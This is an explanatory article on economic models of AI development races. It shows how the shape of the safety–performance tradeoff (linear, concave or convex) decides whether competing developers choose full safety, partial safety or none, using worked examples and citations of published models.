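# Linear and concave safety–capability tradeoffs in AI race models, and when developers choose full safety or none

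## How race models represent a developer's safety choice

An AI race model describes mathematically how companies or states compete to build a powerful AI system when they can improve their chances by taking less care. Economists, philosophers and political scientists use such models to study how much safety a developer gives up when a rival is close behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the first one, and most later models keep its basic assumption that more safety lowers a developer's performance, which determines who wins.

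Depending on the assumptions about the tradeoff between safety and capability, a developer's best choice is either always an extreme (full safety or none) or somewhere in between. In the second case, a developer under more pressure reduces its precautions instead of abandoning them.

A developer that delays a release for extra testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced AI. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from the obvious obstacle to this proposal, that each firm may expect its rival not to slow down.

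### The parts of a race model

The players are developers, which are companies in some models and states in others, and there are often only two. Each developer picks a safety level, s. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, s is the probability that the developer's system causes no disaster, and it ranges from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).

Other models represent the safety choice differently. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), developers decide how tightly to restrict what an AI may do on its own, and a catastrophe follows if the loosest of their restrictions crosses a threshold that nobody knows in advance. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances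 at its own pace, so they exercise caution by developing more slowly.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a state only two choices, pausing (s = 1) or racing (s = 0.85, a 15% risk of catastrophe), on the grounds that governments decide this way. That may be right about governments, but a model with only two options cannot produce partial safety, so its all-or-nothing outcomes are not evidence about the tradeoff itself.

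Performance, p, is whatever counts towards winning after any sacrifice for safety. Armstrong and colleagues calculate a team's score as c − s, where c is its capability before that sacrifice and s is its level of safety. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built a web app for exploring AI competition, uses a more general safety–performance frontier, a curve showing the most performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. With Armstrong and colleagues' formula, this frontier is a straight line.

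Race models then need a rule that turns performance into a chance of winning. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the developer with the highest performance wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, think this assumption is too strong, because research involves luck and a weaker team sometimes makes the discovery first, so their rule gives the weaker team some chance. Jensen and colleagues also give the weaker team a chance, by setting each developer's chance of winning equal to its share of total performance. A developer with a performance of 3 against a rival's 1 therefore wins three times in four.

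The winner gets a prize, V. The loser's payoff depends on its enmity towards the winner, which Armstrong and colleagues represent with a number, e. They score a team's own safe success as 1 and a disaster as 0, and give the loser 1 − e if the rival's system turns out safe. A team with e = 0 therefore does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

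The last part of a race model is the disaster. Models differ on who can cause one. In Armstrong and colleagues' model only the winner can, while Jensen and colleagues also analyse a version in which every developer carries its own independent risk. The safety choice depends most on how much of the harm the developer itself bears, its private loss L. This can be far smaller than the total harm, since many of the people an AI system might hurt are neither its makers nor its customers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms lose only their future profits in a disaster, and they note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also bore some of the wider losses. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), each of N companies counts only one Nth of the danger that its own speed adds.

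### Best responses and equilibria

Suppose two cafés stand on the same street, and each owner picks a closing time between 6 p.m. and midnight. An owner's best response is the closing time that earns the most money, given when the other café closes. If both owners choose best responses to each other, neither can earn more by changing closing time alone, and the pair of closing times is a Nash equilibrium.

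Customers thin out as the evening goes on. Each owner may do best to close at 9 p.m., when an extra hour's takings no longer cover the wages. This is an interior solution, because the best choice lies strictly between the ends of the range. If the street is so busy that every hour until midnight covers its wages, the best choice is at the end of the range, which makes it a corner solution. Closing at 6 p.m. on a very quiet street would be one too. The two kinds of solution respond differently to small changes. A slight rise in wages makes a 9 p.m. closing a little earlier but usually doesn't change a midnight one.

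An equilibrium can leave everyone worse off than they could have been. Two competing shop owners might both prefer that both close at 8 p.m., if late customers would then come earlier, but an owner who closed at 8 alone would lose those customers to the other. The online tutorial *Safety and performance with competing managers* gives a numerical example for AI. Two developers each earn 1 if both act safely. A risky step triples a developer's own payoff but adds a 50% chance that everyone gets nothing. If only one developer takes the step, it can expect 1.5 and its rival 0.5. If both take it, each can expect 0.75. The risky step gives a developer a higher expected payoff whether its rival acts safely (1.5 instead of 1) or takes the step too (0.75 instead of 0.5). Both therefore take it, and each expects less than the 1 it would have earned if both had acted safely.

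Armstrong and colleagues suggest that developers could reach an equilibrium gradually, with each team repeatedly cutting its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts until no team wants to change its precautions further.

### What tighter competition means

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, has proposed defining competitive pressure as the slope of a developer's chance of winning with respect to its investment in winning, with the rival's investment held fixed. This is narrower than the everyday idea of "tight" competition, which can mean a crowded market, hostile rivals, or high stakes. The slope is flat if the contest is a lottery that investment cannot influence, or if a developer is so far ahead or behind that effort cannot change the result. It can be steep when the two developers are close and investment reliably improves performance.

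Race modellers usually use a single number, decisiveness, written m, to set how strongly performance determines the winner. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' rule, developer i's chance of winning against j is e^(m·p_i) / (e^(m·p_i) + e^(m·p_j)), where e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. At m = 0, each developer is equally likely to win. As m grows without limit, the rule approaches Armstrong and colleagues' rule, under which the better performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues connect m to how well developers understand the research, with m low when they must search widely for an idea that works and high when the new technology is an iteration of an old one.

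Gan's version expresses a lab's lead in years, which is easier to picture. In his calibration, a lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three were level. The calibration describes a scenario and does not estimate any real company's position.

Decisiveness and Dafoe's slope are not quite the same under these rules. With two developers and Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula, the slope at a tie is m/4, and it shrinks as the gap grows. At m = 4, it is 1 when the developers are level and only about 0.07 when one leads by a unit of performance. So even a very decisive race can put little pressure on a developer that is far ahead. A linear winning rule avoids this difference because its slope is m everywhere. From here on, "tighter competition" means only a higher m.

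In particular, it will not mean more rivals, because adding a rival changes several things at once and can raise or lower the risk, depending on the model. Polborn finds that developers become more reckless as the contest becomes more decisive, but that two developers are worse than many, at least when a developer would gain less from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe. This is partly because Dafoe's slope is smaller with more developers. Among N evenly matched developers, the slope in Polborn's model is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two developers, 0.19 for four and 0.09 for ten, since a small extra push seldom changes who wins when there are many competitors. In Gan's model, by contrast, an added lab makes every lab more eager to race, mainly because there is one more rival to take the prize from and each lab takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates.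 In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and the same Polborn also find that splitting an industry into more firms raises the risk, by moving a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed.

The size of the prize is harder to separate from decisiveness because simple models multiply the two. A little extra performance is worth V times the slope, so doubling either has the same effect on the developer's choice. In Gan's calibration, the speed of the race determines only the product of contest sensitivity and the prize's share of industry value, so Gan has to assume the share to estimate the sensitivity. But prize size and decisiveness can change separately. If customers can easily switch to a better model that arrives later, an early lead decides less, even though the market is worth as much as before.

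Enmity changes how bad it is to lose, but not the odds of losing. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Dafoe, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, treats enmity between states separately from the gap in their capabilities. When the states are only moderately hostile, the trailing state uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

### The example race

A race small enough to solve by hand will carry the argument from here. Two developers, i and j, each choose a safety level between 0 and 1. Each one's performance, also between 0 and 1, then follows from its frontier. The rest is two formulas:

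- chance that i wins = 1/2 + m(p_i − p_j)
- payoff to i = V × (chance that i wins) − L(1 − s_i)

The prize V is 20 and the private disaster loss L is 5. Decisiveness m ranges from 0 to 0.5. Since no lead can exceed 1, capping m at 0.5 keeps the chance of winning between 0% and 100%.

| Lead in performance | m = 0.1 | m = 0.25 | m = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 52.5% | 55% |
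| 0.5 | 55% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 1 | 60% | 75% | 100% |

The winning rule is standard in contest theory. *Difference-Form Contests and the Robustness of All-Pay Auctions* (Che and Gale, 2000) studies it for two players who spend resources to win, whereas the developers here give up safety.

If both developers have a safety level of 0.8 and equal performance, each expects a payoff of 20 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.2 = 9. Suppose developer i can gain 0.1 of performance by cutting its safety to 0.7. At m = 0.1, the cut lowers i's payoff to 20 × 0.51 − 5 × 0.3 = 8.7. At m = 0.5, it raises i's payoff to 20 × 0.55 − 5 × 0.3 = 9.5, and the rival's payoff falls from 9 to 8 even though the rival has changed nothing.

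This race is simpler than most published ones. One simplification is that developer j's performance lowers i's payoff by the same amount whatever i does, so i has the same best response to a careful rival as to a reckless one. Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya (2016), in *Difference-Form Persuasion Contests*, found that a side's best effort likewise doesn't depend on its rival's in contests whose odds also depend on a plain difference between the two sides. This independence makes the equilibrium easy to find, but it leaves out the trust problem that Roussel and colleagues describe, in which each state would pause if it could count on the other to do so.

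The payoff also leaves out the harm that j's disaster would do to i. Subtracting a separate loss for that harm would not change i's choice, because i does not control s_j. A more important simplification is that the winner keeps the prize even if its system causes a disaster, and only has to pay L. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster destroys the prize. An L of only a quarter of V also suits a disaster that a company could survive, such as a costly lawsuit, better than one that kills everybody. Roussel and colleagues let the loss from a catastrophe exceed the value of winning.

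As m rises from 0 to 0.5, the reward for a little extra performance grows smoothly, and neither formula has a jump. Does the developers' safety also fall smoothly, or does it stay at 1 and then drop straight to 0, and what determines which happens?

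## Linear, concave and convex tradeoffs and where each comes from

The example race still needs a frontier to specify how much performance a developer loses by being safer. The important quantity is the marginal loss, the performance a developer gives up for the next small increase in s. This loss is constant on a linear frontier, starts low and rises with s on a concave one, and starts high and falls on a convex one.

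The table gives one example of each shape and lists how much performance is lost with each additional quarter of safety. All three frontiers run from a performance of 1 with no safety to 0 with full safety.

| Increase in safety | Linear | Concave | Convex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.032 | 0.750 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.250 | 0.205 | 0.068 |
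| 0.75 to 1 | 0.250 | 0.661 | 0.018 |

A developer halfway to full safety has a performance of 0.5 on the linear frontier, 0.87 on the concave frontier and 0.09 on the convex frontier.

The terms are easy to mix up because the same tradeoff is concave when plotted as the performance that remains at each level of safety, and convex when plotted as the performance lost. In both plots, each additional unit of safety reduces performance by more than the last.

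### Returns to compute

One source of the shape is how results grow with resources. Jensen and colleagues write X_s for the compute (computing power) that a developer puts into safety and X_p for what it puts into performance. Two production functions turn these amounts into results:

- safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)
- performance: p = B × X_p^β

A and B are the developer's productivity at each task. The exponents α and β are the returns to compute. With an exponent of 1, doubling compute doubles the result. With an exponent of 1/2, the developer must quadruple compute to double the result. With an exponent of 2, doubling compute quadruples the result. The remaining parameter, θ, makes safety depend on performance.

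For the simplest case, set A and B to 1, θ to 0 and both exponents to the same number, 1/k, and give the developer a fixed compute budget of 1. Since s = X_s^(1/k), a safety level of s takes s^k of compute. A performance of p takes p^k in the same way. The two amounts have to add up to the budget, so the frontier is

s^k + p^k = 1

With constant returns (k = 1), the tradeoff is the straight line p = 1 − s. With square-root returns (k = 2) it is a quarter circle, and with increasing returns (k below 1) it is a convex curve. The columns of the table above use k = 1, k = 2 and k = 1/2. Economists call these curves constant elasticity of transformation frontiers, and *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) applies them to a worker who divides a fixed budget of effort between tasks.

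Square-root returns bend the frontier because each extra unit of compute adds less than the one before. If a developer with all its compute in performance moves 1% of it to safety, safety rises from 0 to 0.1, the square root of 0.01, while performance falls only from 1 to 0.995, the square root of 0.99. At a safety level of 0.9, the developer already spends 81% of its compute on safety. Gaining the last 0.1 of safety takes the remaining 19% and reduces performance from 0.44 to 0.

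In general, the rate at which capability falls as safety rises on these frontiers is (s/p)^(k−1). For the quarter circle, this rate is s/p, which is 0.75 at s = 0.6 and p = 0.8, and 1.33 at s = 0.8 and p = 0.6. For the line, it is always 1.

The exponents don't have to be equal for the frontier to be concave. If one is below 1, the other can be anything up to 1, so diminishing returns on one side are enough when the other has constant returns. If one exponent is above 1 and the other below, the frontier can be convex in one part and concave in another. With α = 2 and β = 1/2, each successive quarter of safety reduces capability by 0.29, 0.17, 0.18 and 0.37, so the reduction gets smaller at first and larger later.

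Jensen and colleagues chose power functions because the performance of neural networks tends to grow with compute in that way. They note that far less research exists on how safety grows with compute, and they rely on results from some safety benchmarks. This evidence supports the form of the functions, but it doesn't settle whether returns diminish or whether the frontier is concave, because a power function can have any exponent.

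Recent models mostly assume diminishing returns. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes a lab that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Quadrupling the compute for capability research only doubles its pace. Half of the lab's initial safety learning needs no dedicated compute (it can come from studying deployed models, for example), and the other half grows with the square root of safety compute. If customers keep their 45%, Gan's formulas imply a concave frontier. Raising safety's share from 5% to 10% speeds up safety learning by 21% and slows capability research by 5%. Raising it from 35% to 55% adds only about a third of the original learning speed and stops capability research. Using the same formula, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates that a lab which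 moved all its compute into safety research, 20 times the original share, would learn only 2.74 times as fast. Gan assumed these returns for a scenario and did not estimate them from data.

A frontier can also be flat near the no-safety end. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a "performance boundary", a level beyond which more performance is prohibitively costly. A developer at the boundary gains almost nothing by taking more risk, so a new safety technique makes its system safer. A developer far from the boundary may instead use the technique to increase performance while keeping risk at or near its old level.

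### When performance makes safety harder

When θ = 0, safety depends only on the compute devoted to it. When θ is positive, higher performance reduces the safety that a given amount of safety compute produces, perhaps because a more capable system is harder to check. At θ = 1, a developer that doubles its performance without changing its safety compute halves s. Jensen and colleagues also allow a negative θ, for products that sell only if they are safe, such as self-driving cars.

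They find that, among identical developers, more expensive compute makes AI safer only if θ is greater than α/β. When compute costs more, developers buy less of it for both safety and performance, and the two cuts can have opposite effects on s. Suppose both exponents are 1/2, so that the threshold is 1, and developers halve both kinds of compute. Halving safety compute multiplies s by 0.71. Halving performance compute also multiplies p by 0.71, which makes safety easier to achieve if θ is positive. At θ = 1 the two effects cancel. At θ = 2 the effect of lower performance is larger, so s rises by 41%. At θ = 0 lower performance has no effect on s, so s falls by 29%.

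This arithmetic explains the result but doesn't prove it, because developers would not cut both kinds of compute in exactly equal proportion. Jensen and colleagues found the equilibria by computer, checked the claim at a finite set of parameter values, and present it as a robust observation about the model, not a theorem. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, connects the result to the case for slowing AI development. If safety needs a growing share of compute as systems become more capable, a price rise that holds back both kinds of research is likely to help.

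Jensen and colleagues define s as the odds of avoiding a disaster, not the probability. Odds of s correspond to a probability of s/(1 + s), so odds of 3 are a probability of 3/4. If s is the odds, the end of the quarter circle at s = 1 is an even chance of disaster, and no finite amount of compute achieves full safety. The example race requires a probability, so s is a probability wherever the family s^k + p^k = 1 appears below. This changes the unit of s but keeps the shapes that come from returns to compute.

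### Taking the cheapest measures first

A frontier can also be concave when nothing has diminishing returns. In an invented example, a developer's system has a 90% chance of causing a disaster without precautions, four precautions are available, and performance is scored out of 100.

| Measure | Points of risk removed | Performance cost | Cost per point of risk | Safety so far | Performance left |
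| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | – | 0.10 | 100 |
| Filter | 40 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.50 | 99 |
| Monitoring | 30 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 96 |
| Outside test | 15 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 90 |
| Delay | 5 | 15 | 3 | 1.00 | 75 |

A developer that wants as much performance as possible at each level of safety adopts the measures in order, starting with the one that loses the least performance per point of risk removed. Each measure then loses more performance per point than the one before, because the developer has sorted them that way. If it adopted them in the reverse order, it would still end with full safety and a performance of 75, but it would do much worse along the way. After the delay and the outside test, it would have a safety level of only 0.30 and a performance of 79. The four measures allow 16 combinations, and 11 of them are worse in both safety and performance than one of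 the five in the table.

If the developer can apply a measure in part, say by monitoring half of all conversations for half the performance loss and half the risk reduction, the frontier runs straight from each row to the next. It is concave overall but consists of four straight pieces. Along each piece, the performance lost per point of risk removed is constant, so if the first half of a measure is worthwhile, the second half is too. The developer therefore adopts each measure in full or not at all. A developer willing to lose up to 0.2 of performance per point of risk removed adopts only the filter and the monitoring. Raising that limit to 0.3 changes nothing, but at 0.5 the developer adds the whole outside test. With hundreds of small measures instead of four large ones, the frontier would look like a smooth curve and the steps in the developer's choices would be hard to notice.

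Real measures also overlap, which makes the frontier more concave. If two monitors reduce capability equally and each catch half of whatever reaches them, the first removes 50% of the risk and the second only 25%. A single measure can also reduce capability more steeply as developers apply more of it. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a little safety training data hardly reduces a model's capability, while too much makes it refuse harmless requests.

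The sorting argument assumes that developers choose safety measures by how much of a burden they impose. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to implement and does little damage to general capabilities. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, is more doubtful in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. It thinks the assumption suits a developer that takes the risks seriously but has a rival close behind. The assumption also suits a company whose safety-minded staff can win concessions up to some total burden, because the staff will ask for the measures that remove the most risk within that limit.

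But a company that adopts precautions mainly to satisfy regulators, the public or badly informed employees will choose whatever satisfies them most easily, which may have little to do with how much risk a measure removes. If the developer in the table picks the delay because outsiders can easily verify it, it ends up with a safety level of 0.15 and a performance of 85, whereas the filter alone would have given it 0.50 and 99. The company is then below the concave frontier. Redwood considers this situation plausibly the more important one.

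### What makes a frontier convex

The first units of safety can lower performance the most if a developer has to accept a fixed loss before it can remove any risk. Suppose it must first build a secure testing facility, which lowers performance by 10 points, and then loses 1 more point for every 10 points of risk it removes. Removing the first 10 points of risk lowers performance by 11 points, and removing the next 10 lowers it by only 1. The average loss of performance per point of risk removed falls from 1.1 points for the first 10 points of risk to 0.3 for 50.

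Measures that work only in combination have a similar effect. A thief who wants to copy a company's trained model needs only one way in. If there are three, and closing each lowers performance by 5 points, the company gets no protection from the first 10 points it gives up and full protection from the last 5. Economists call this a weakest-link technology. Polborn uses the term for competing developers, where the least careful one determines the danger to everybody, but it can also describe a single company's precautions. Closing all three ways in on only half of the servers doesn't help either, because the thief can use the other half.

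The three closures can't be sorted by cost because none of them has its own cost per point of risk. The company can still treat them as one measure with a cost of 15. If theft accounts for 30 points of risk, this package costs 0.5 per point, which would place it between the outside test and the delay in the earlier table. A developer with many such packages would again have a frontier that is concave overall, with a convex dent where each package is incomplete. The frontier is convex as a whole only if most of the safety measures available to the developer share a fixed cost or depend on one another.

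### The shape depends on the unit

The same developer can have a linear, concave or convex frontier depending on how safety is measured. Suppose a developer's system would certainly cause a disaster without precautions, and each tenth of the budget moved to safety lowers performance by 0.1 and halves the remaining risk.

| Share of budget spent on safety | Performance | Probability of no disaster | Odds of no disaster |
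| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.875 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9375 | 15 |

Performance falls in a straight line as spending on safety rises. The frontier is concave when performance is plotted against the probability of safety, because equal sacrifices of performance raise that probability by 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. It is convex when performance is plotted against the odds of safety, because the same sacrifices raise the odds by 1, then 2, then 4.

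Safety should be measured in the unit used in the developer's payoff, which is probability. In the example race, a developer loses L(1 − s) through its own disasters. With L = 5, each percentage point of risk lowers its payoff by 0.05, whether the risk falls from 90% to 89% or from 1% to zero. Only a frontier drawn in probabilities can be compared directly with that loss. A frontier that is straight in terms of safety spending is of little use until we know how much risk the spending removes. Gan measures safety knowledge in another unit, in which a fixed addition always halves the danger at every later stage, so a straight frontier in that unit would also bend when redrawn in probabilities.

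Performance raises the same problem. Redwood Research sometimes defines an AI system's usefulness as the probability that nobody else causes a catastrophe, and sometimes as the speed of the developer's progress, in which case a precaution might slow progress by 20%. Either definition can work, but if usefulness means speed, the developer's payoff also has to account for how going faster or slower changes the risk.

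Polborn makes a similar point about strength, the counterpart of performance in that model. A developer's strength equals x, the freedom it allows its AI. Polborn points out that making strength some increasing function of x would give the same game, since one can relabel the function as x. Relabelling changes how the chance of catastrophe grows with x, but Polborn leaves that relationship open, so the model already covers the relabelled version.

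Changing how performance is measured can turn returns to compute into decisiveness. In Jensen and colleagues' model, equally productive developers win in proportion to X_p^β. Measuring performance directly in compute would move β from the production function into the winning rule, where it would play the same role as Polborn's decisiveness parameter. Two papers can therefore assume differently shaped frontiers and still describe the same race, if their winning rules offset the difference.

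In the example race, a developer's chance of winning is linear in performance and its disaster loss is linear in the probability of disaster, so any curvature in the developer's problem has to come from the frontier.

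## Why a linear tradeoff gives all or nothing and a concave one gives partial safety

If both developers in the example race have the linear frontier, p = 1 − s, the payoff formula becomes

payoff to i = 5 + 20m × s_j + (5 − 20m) × s_i

Developer i controls only s_i, so its choice depends on the sign of L − mV, which here is 5 − 20m. When m is below 0.25, more safety always raises i's payoff, so i chooses full safety. When m is above 0.25, more safety always lowers the payoff, so i chooses none. The rival's safety changes i's payoff but not which choice is better. Developer j faces the same calculation, so it makes the same choice.

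A tiny incentive can flip the developers' choice from full safety to none and halve their expected payoffs. At m = 0.24, going from no safety to full safety adds 0.2 to a developer's payoff, and at m = 0.26 it subtracts 0.2. Two fully safe developers expect 10 each. At m = 0.26, a developer that drops all its precautions while its rival keeps them expects 10.2, and the rival expects 4.8. Both therefore drop them, and each expects 5.

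At exactly 0.25, i's payoff is 5 + 5 × s_j, which depends only on the rival's safety level. So every safety level is equally good for i, and any pair of safety levels is a Nash equilibrium.

The prize of 20 and the loss of 5 are illustrative values that keep the arithmetic easy, so the threshold of 0.25 is not an estimate. The general threshold is m = L/V. A lower safety tax, Jensen and colleagues' term for the performance lost by investing in safe systems, moves the threshold but doesn't make the change in safety gradual. If full safety took away only half of a developer's performance (p = 1 − s/2), the threshold would be 0.5, and safety would still drop from 1 to 0 there.

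### The premises behind the corners

The argument needs four premises:

1. Each unit of safety costs the same amount of performance.
2. Each unit of performance adds the same amount to the chance of winning.
3. Each unit of safety saves the same amount in expected disaster losses.
4. The developer subtracts those losses from its expected prize.

Suppose developer i raises s by 0.1. Its performance falls by 0.1, which lowers its chance of winning by 0.1m and its expected prize by 2m, but its expected disaster losses fall by 0.5. Both amounts are the same whether s goes from 0 to 0.1 or from 0.9 to 1. If the first increase is worth making, so is the last, and the developer has no reason to stop in between.

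Partial safety can appear on a linear frontier if one of the other premises fails, such as the one about the chance of winning. Under Che and Gale's rule, as Skaperdas and colleagues set it out, that chance is linear in a developer's lead only between 0% and 100%. The example race stays within those limits, but if m were 1, a lead of 0.5 would guarantee victory. A developer facing a fully safe rival would then cut its safety only to 0.5, for a payoff of 17.5. Cutting it to zero would not improve its chance of winning and would lower the payoff to 15.

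Disaster losses can also make the payoff curved. For example, if a regulator barely punishes small risks but punishes large ones severely, the developer might lose 5(1 − s)² instead of 5(1 − s). The best safety level on the linear frontier is then 1 − 2m, which is 0.8 at m = 0.1 and 0.5 at m = 0.25. The last premise fails in Armstrong and colleagues' model. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates that model, the winner enjoys the prize only if it avoids a disaster, so safety multiplies the value of winning.

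Economics textbooks describe the same all-or-nothing result for perfect substitutes, which are goods that a buyer will always swap at a fixed rate. In Oregon State University's *Consumer Choice*, a shopper who likes Coke and Pepsi equally buys only Coke if Coke costs $1 and Pepsi $1.50. If they cost the same, any mix is as good as any other. In the example race, a unit of safety is worth L to the developer and a unit of performance is worth mV. The linear frontier lets the developer exchange them one for one, as if they had the same price, so it chooses only the more valuable one.

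Consumers in textbook models usually buy some of each good because they value an extra unit less when they already have a lot of it. Their preferences are curved and their budget line is straight. A developer on a concave frontier still has linear preferences, but the limit on what it can have is curved.

### Partial safety on the quarter circle

On the quarter circle, s² + p² = 1, the developer should stop adding safety where the next unit would lose as much in the race as it would save in disaster losses. This is the first-order condition.

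When m = 0.25, a developer with s = 0.6 and p = 0.8 that adds another 0.01 of safety gives up about 0.0075 of performance. That loses it 20 × 0.25 × 0.0075 = 0.0375 in the race but saves it 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, so it should add the safety. At s = 0.8 and p = 0.6, another 0.01 of safety loses about 0.067 in the race and still saves only 0.05, so the developer already has too much safety. The loss and the saving are equal at s = 0.71.

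For any m, safety costs mV × s/p per unit in the race and saves L. Setting these equal and using s² + p² = 1 gives

s = L / √(L² + (mV)²)

| Decisiveness m | Safety, linear frontier | Safety, quarter circle | Performance, quarter circle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| 0.24 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | any level | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.26 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

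On the quarter circle, safety declines smoothly as m passes 0.25. Raising m from 0.24 to 0.26 lowers safety by about 0.03, whereas the same increase on the linear frontier reduces it from full to zero.

The all-or-nothing outcome can be safer than partial safety. Below 0.25, developers choose full safety on the linear frontier but not on the quarter circle, even though the quarter circle gives them more performance at every safety level between the ends. This is because raising safety from 0.93 to 1 removes the remaining 0.37 of performance on the quarter circle, but only 0.07 on the linear frontier.

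The developers would still gain from an agreement. At m = 0.5 on the quarter circle, each expects 7.2, compared with 10 if both were fully safe. They lose less from competing than on the linear frontier, where each gets 5.

On a concave frontier, each further unit of safety requires giving up more capability than the last, so in this race a point that meets the first-order condition must be the best choice. Skaperdas and colleagues use the same reasoning for contests in which two sides spend money to persuade an audience. They assume diminishing returns to spending and find equilibria in which both sides spend a definite, positive amount. They point out that Che and Gale's contest, which uses a linear rule, has no such equilibrium.

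Labs in Gan's model stop at an interior point by a similar comparison, but they choose how fast to develop, and their payoffs multiply survival by the prize. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard (the monthly rates of catastrophe summed over the whole period) by at least 0.083, of which about 0.075 is due to competition for the prize. If a single rule set the pace for every lab, a reduction of 0.0025 would justify the extra month.

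### The first unit of safety

A concave frontier can still lead to no safety at all. Consider p = 1 − s/2 − s²/2, which also runs from a performance of 1 to 0 and gets steeper all the way. Here the first units of safety cost 0.5 of performance per unit of safety, and the last ones cost 1.5. The first-order condition gives

s = L/(mV) − 1/2 = 1/(4m) − 1/2

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. The developer is fully safe up to m = 1/6. Its safety then falls smoothly, to 0.75 at m = 0.2, 0.5 at m = 0.25 and 0.125 at m = 0.4, and reaches zero at m = 1/2.

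A developer gives up full safety once the last unit of safety hurts its position in the race by more than the unit's benefit, and it gives up all safety once this is true of even the first unit. If the frontier is linear or concave, the first threshold is L/V divided by the performance lost to the last unit, and the second is L/V divided by the performance lost to the first unit.

| Frontier | Cost of first unit | Cost of last unit | Full safety | No safety |
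| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p = 1 − s | 1 | 1 | m below 1/4 | m above 1/4 |
| p = 1 − s/2 − s²/2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | m up to 1/6 | m from 1/2 |
| Quarter circle | 0 | unlimited | only at m = 0 | never |

On the linear frontier, each unit of safety reduces capability by the same amount, so the developer chooses partial safety only at a single value of m. On the quarter circle, the capability lost per unit of safety starts at zero, so the developer always chooses some safety. Curvature spreads the fall in safety over a range of m, but it is the zero initial loss that keeps safety above zero however decisive the race becomes. The loss also starts at zero on every frontier s^k + p^k = 1 with k above 1, although safety falls much more abruptly when k is close to 1.

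Consumers behave similarly. A microeconomics textbook from Macmillan explains that people usually want at least a little of a good when the first bit is worth the most to them, but that some preferences and prices lead them to buy none. Skaperdas and colleagues give two formulas for the chance of finding favourable evidence. Both have diminishing returns, but they differ in their slope at zero spending. The first is √(R/K), where R is a side's spending and K is a constant. Its slope at zero is infinite, so each side spends something however small the prize. The second is (R + ψ)/(R + 1), with ψ between 0 and 1. Its slope at zero is only 1 − ψ, so a side with a small enough prize spends nothing.

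In a particular race, a developer may adopt some safety even if the first unit reduces performance. With V = 20 and L = 5, it accepts a precaution that reduces performance by less than 1/(4m) per unit of safety, and this limit is still 0.5 when m is at its maximum. Of the four precautions listed earlier, only the delay exceeds 0.5, so the developer adopts the other three at every m in the example race. It adds the delay only when m is below about 0.08. Over the rest of the range, its safety stays at a partial level of 0.95 regardless of competition, because the best choice is at a kink between two straight pieces of the frontier.

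Some precautions also improve performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. This improves their performance and makes them easier to oversee. A developer that cares nothing about safety would adopt such a design anyway, so it is already in place at the starting point of the frontier, before the developer has given up any performance for safety.

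A developer with little to lose also chooses little safety, even when the first small amount of safety barely reduces capability. If L were 0.5 instead of 5, a developer on the quarter circle would choose a safety level of 0.05 at m = 0.5, which is above zero but amounts to almost no care. If L were zero, it would choose no safety.

### Corners on a convex frontier

The convex frontier √s + √p = 1 has the same two ends as the linear one and lies below it everywhere else. The ends therefore give the same payoffs as before, and every choice between them gives a lower payoff than on the line. No point on the line beats the better end, so no point on the convex frontier does either. The developer again chooses full safety below m = 0.25 and none above it. At exactly 0.25, the two ends are equally good and every choice between them is worse.

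Here the first-order condition identifies the worst choice. At m = 0.25 it holds at s = 0.25 and p = 0.25, where a developer facing a fully safe rival expects 7.5, while either extreme would give it 10. W. W. Norton's *Choice* (2010), a set of slides for Varian's microeconomics textbook, shows that for shoppers with non-convex preferences, the point where the slopes match is likewise not the best bundle they can afford.

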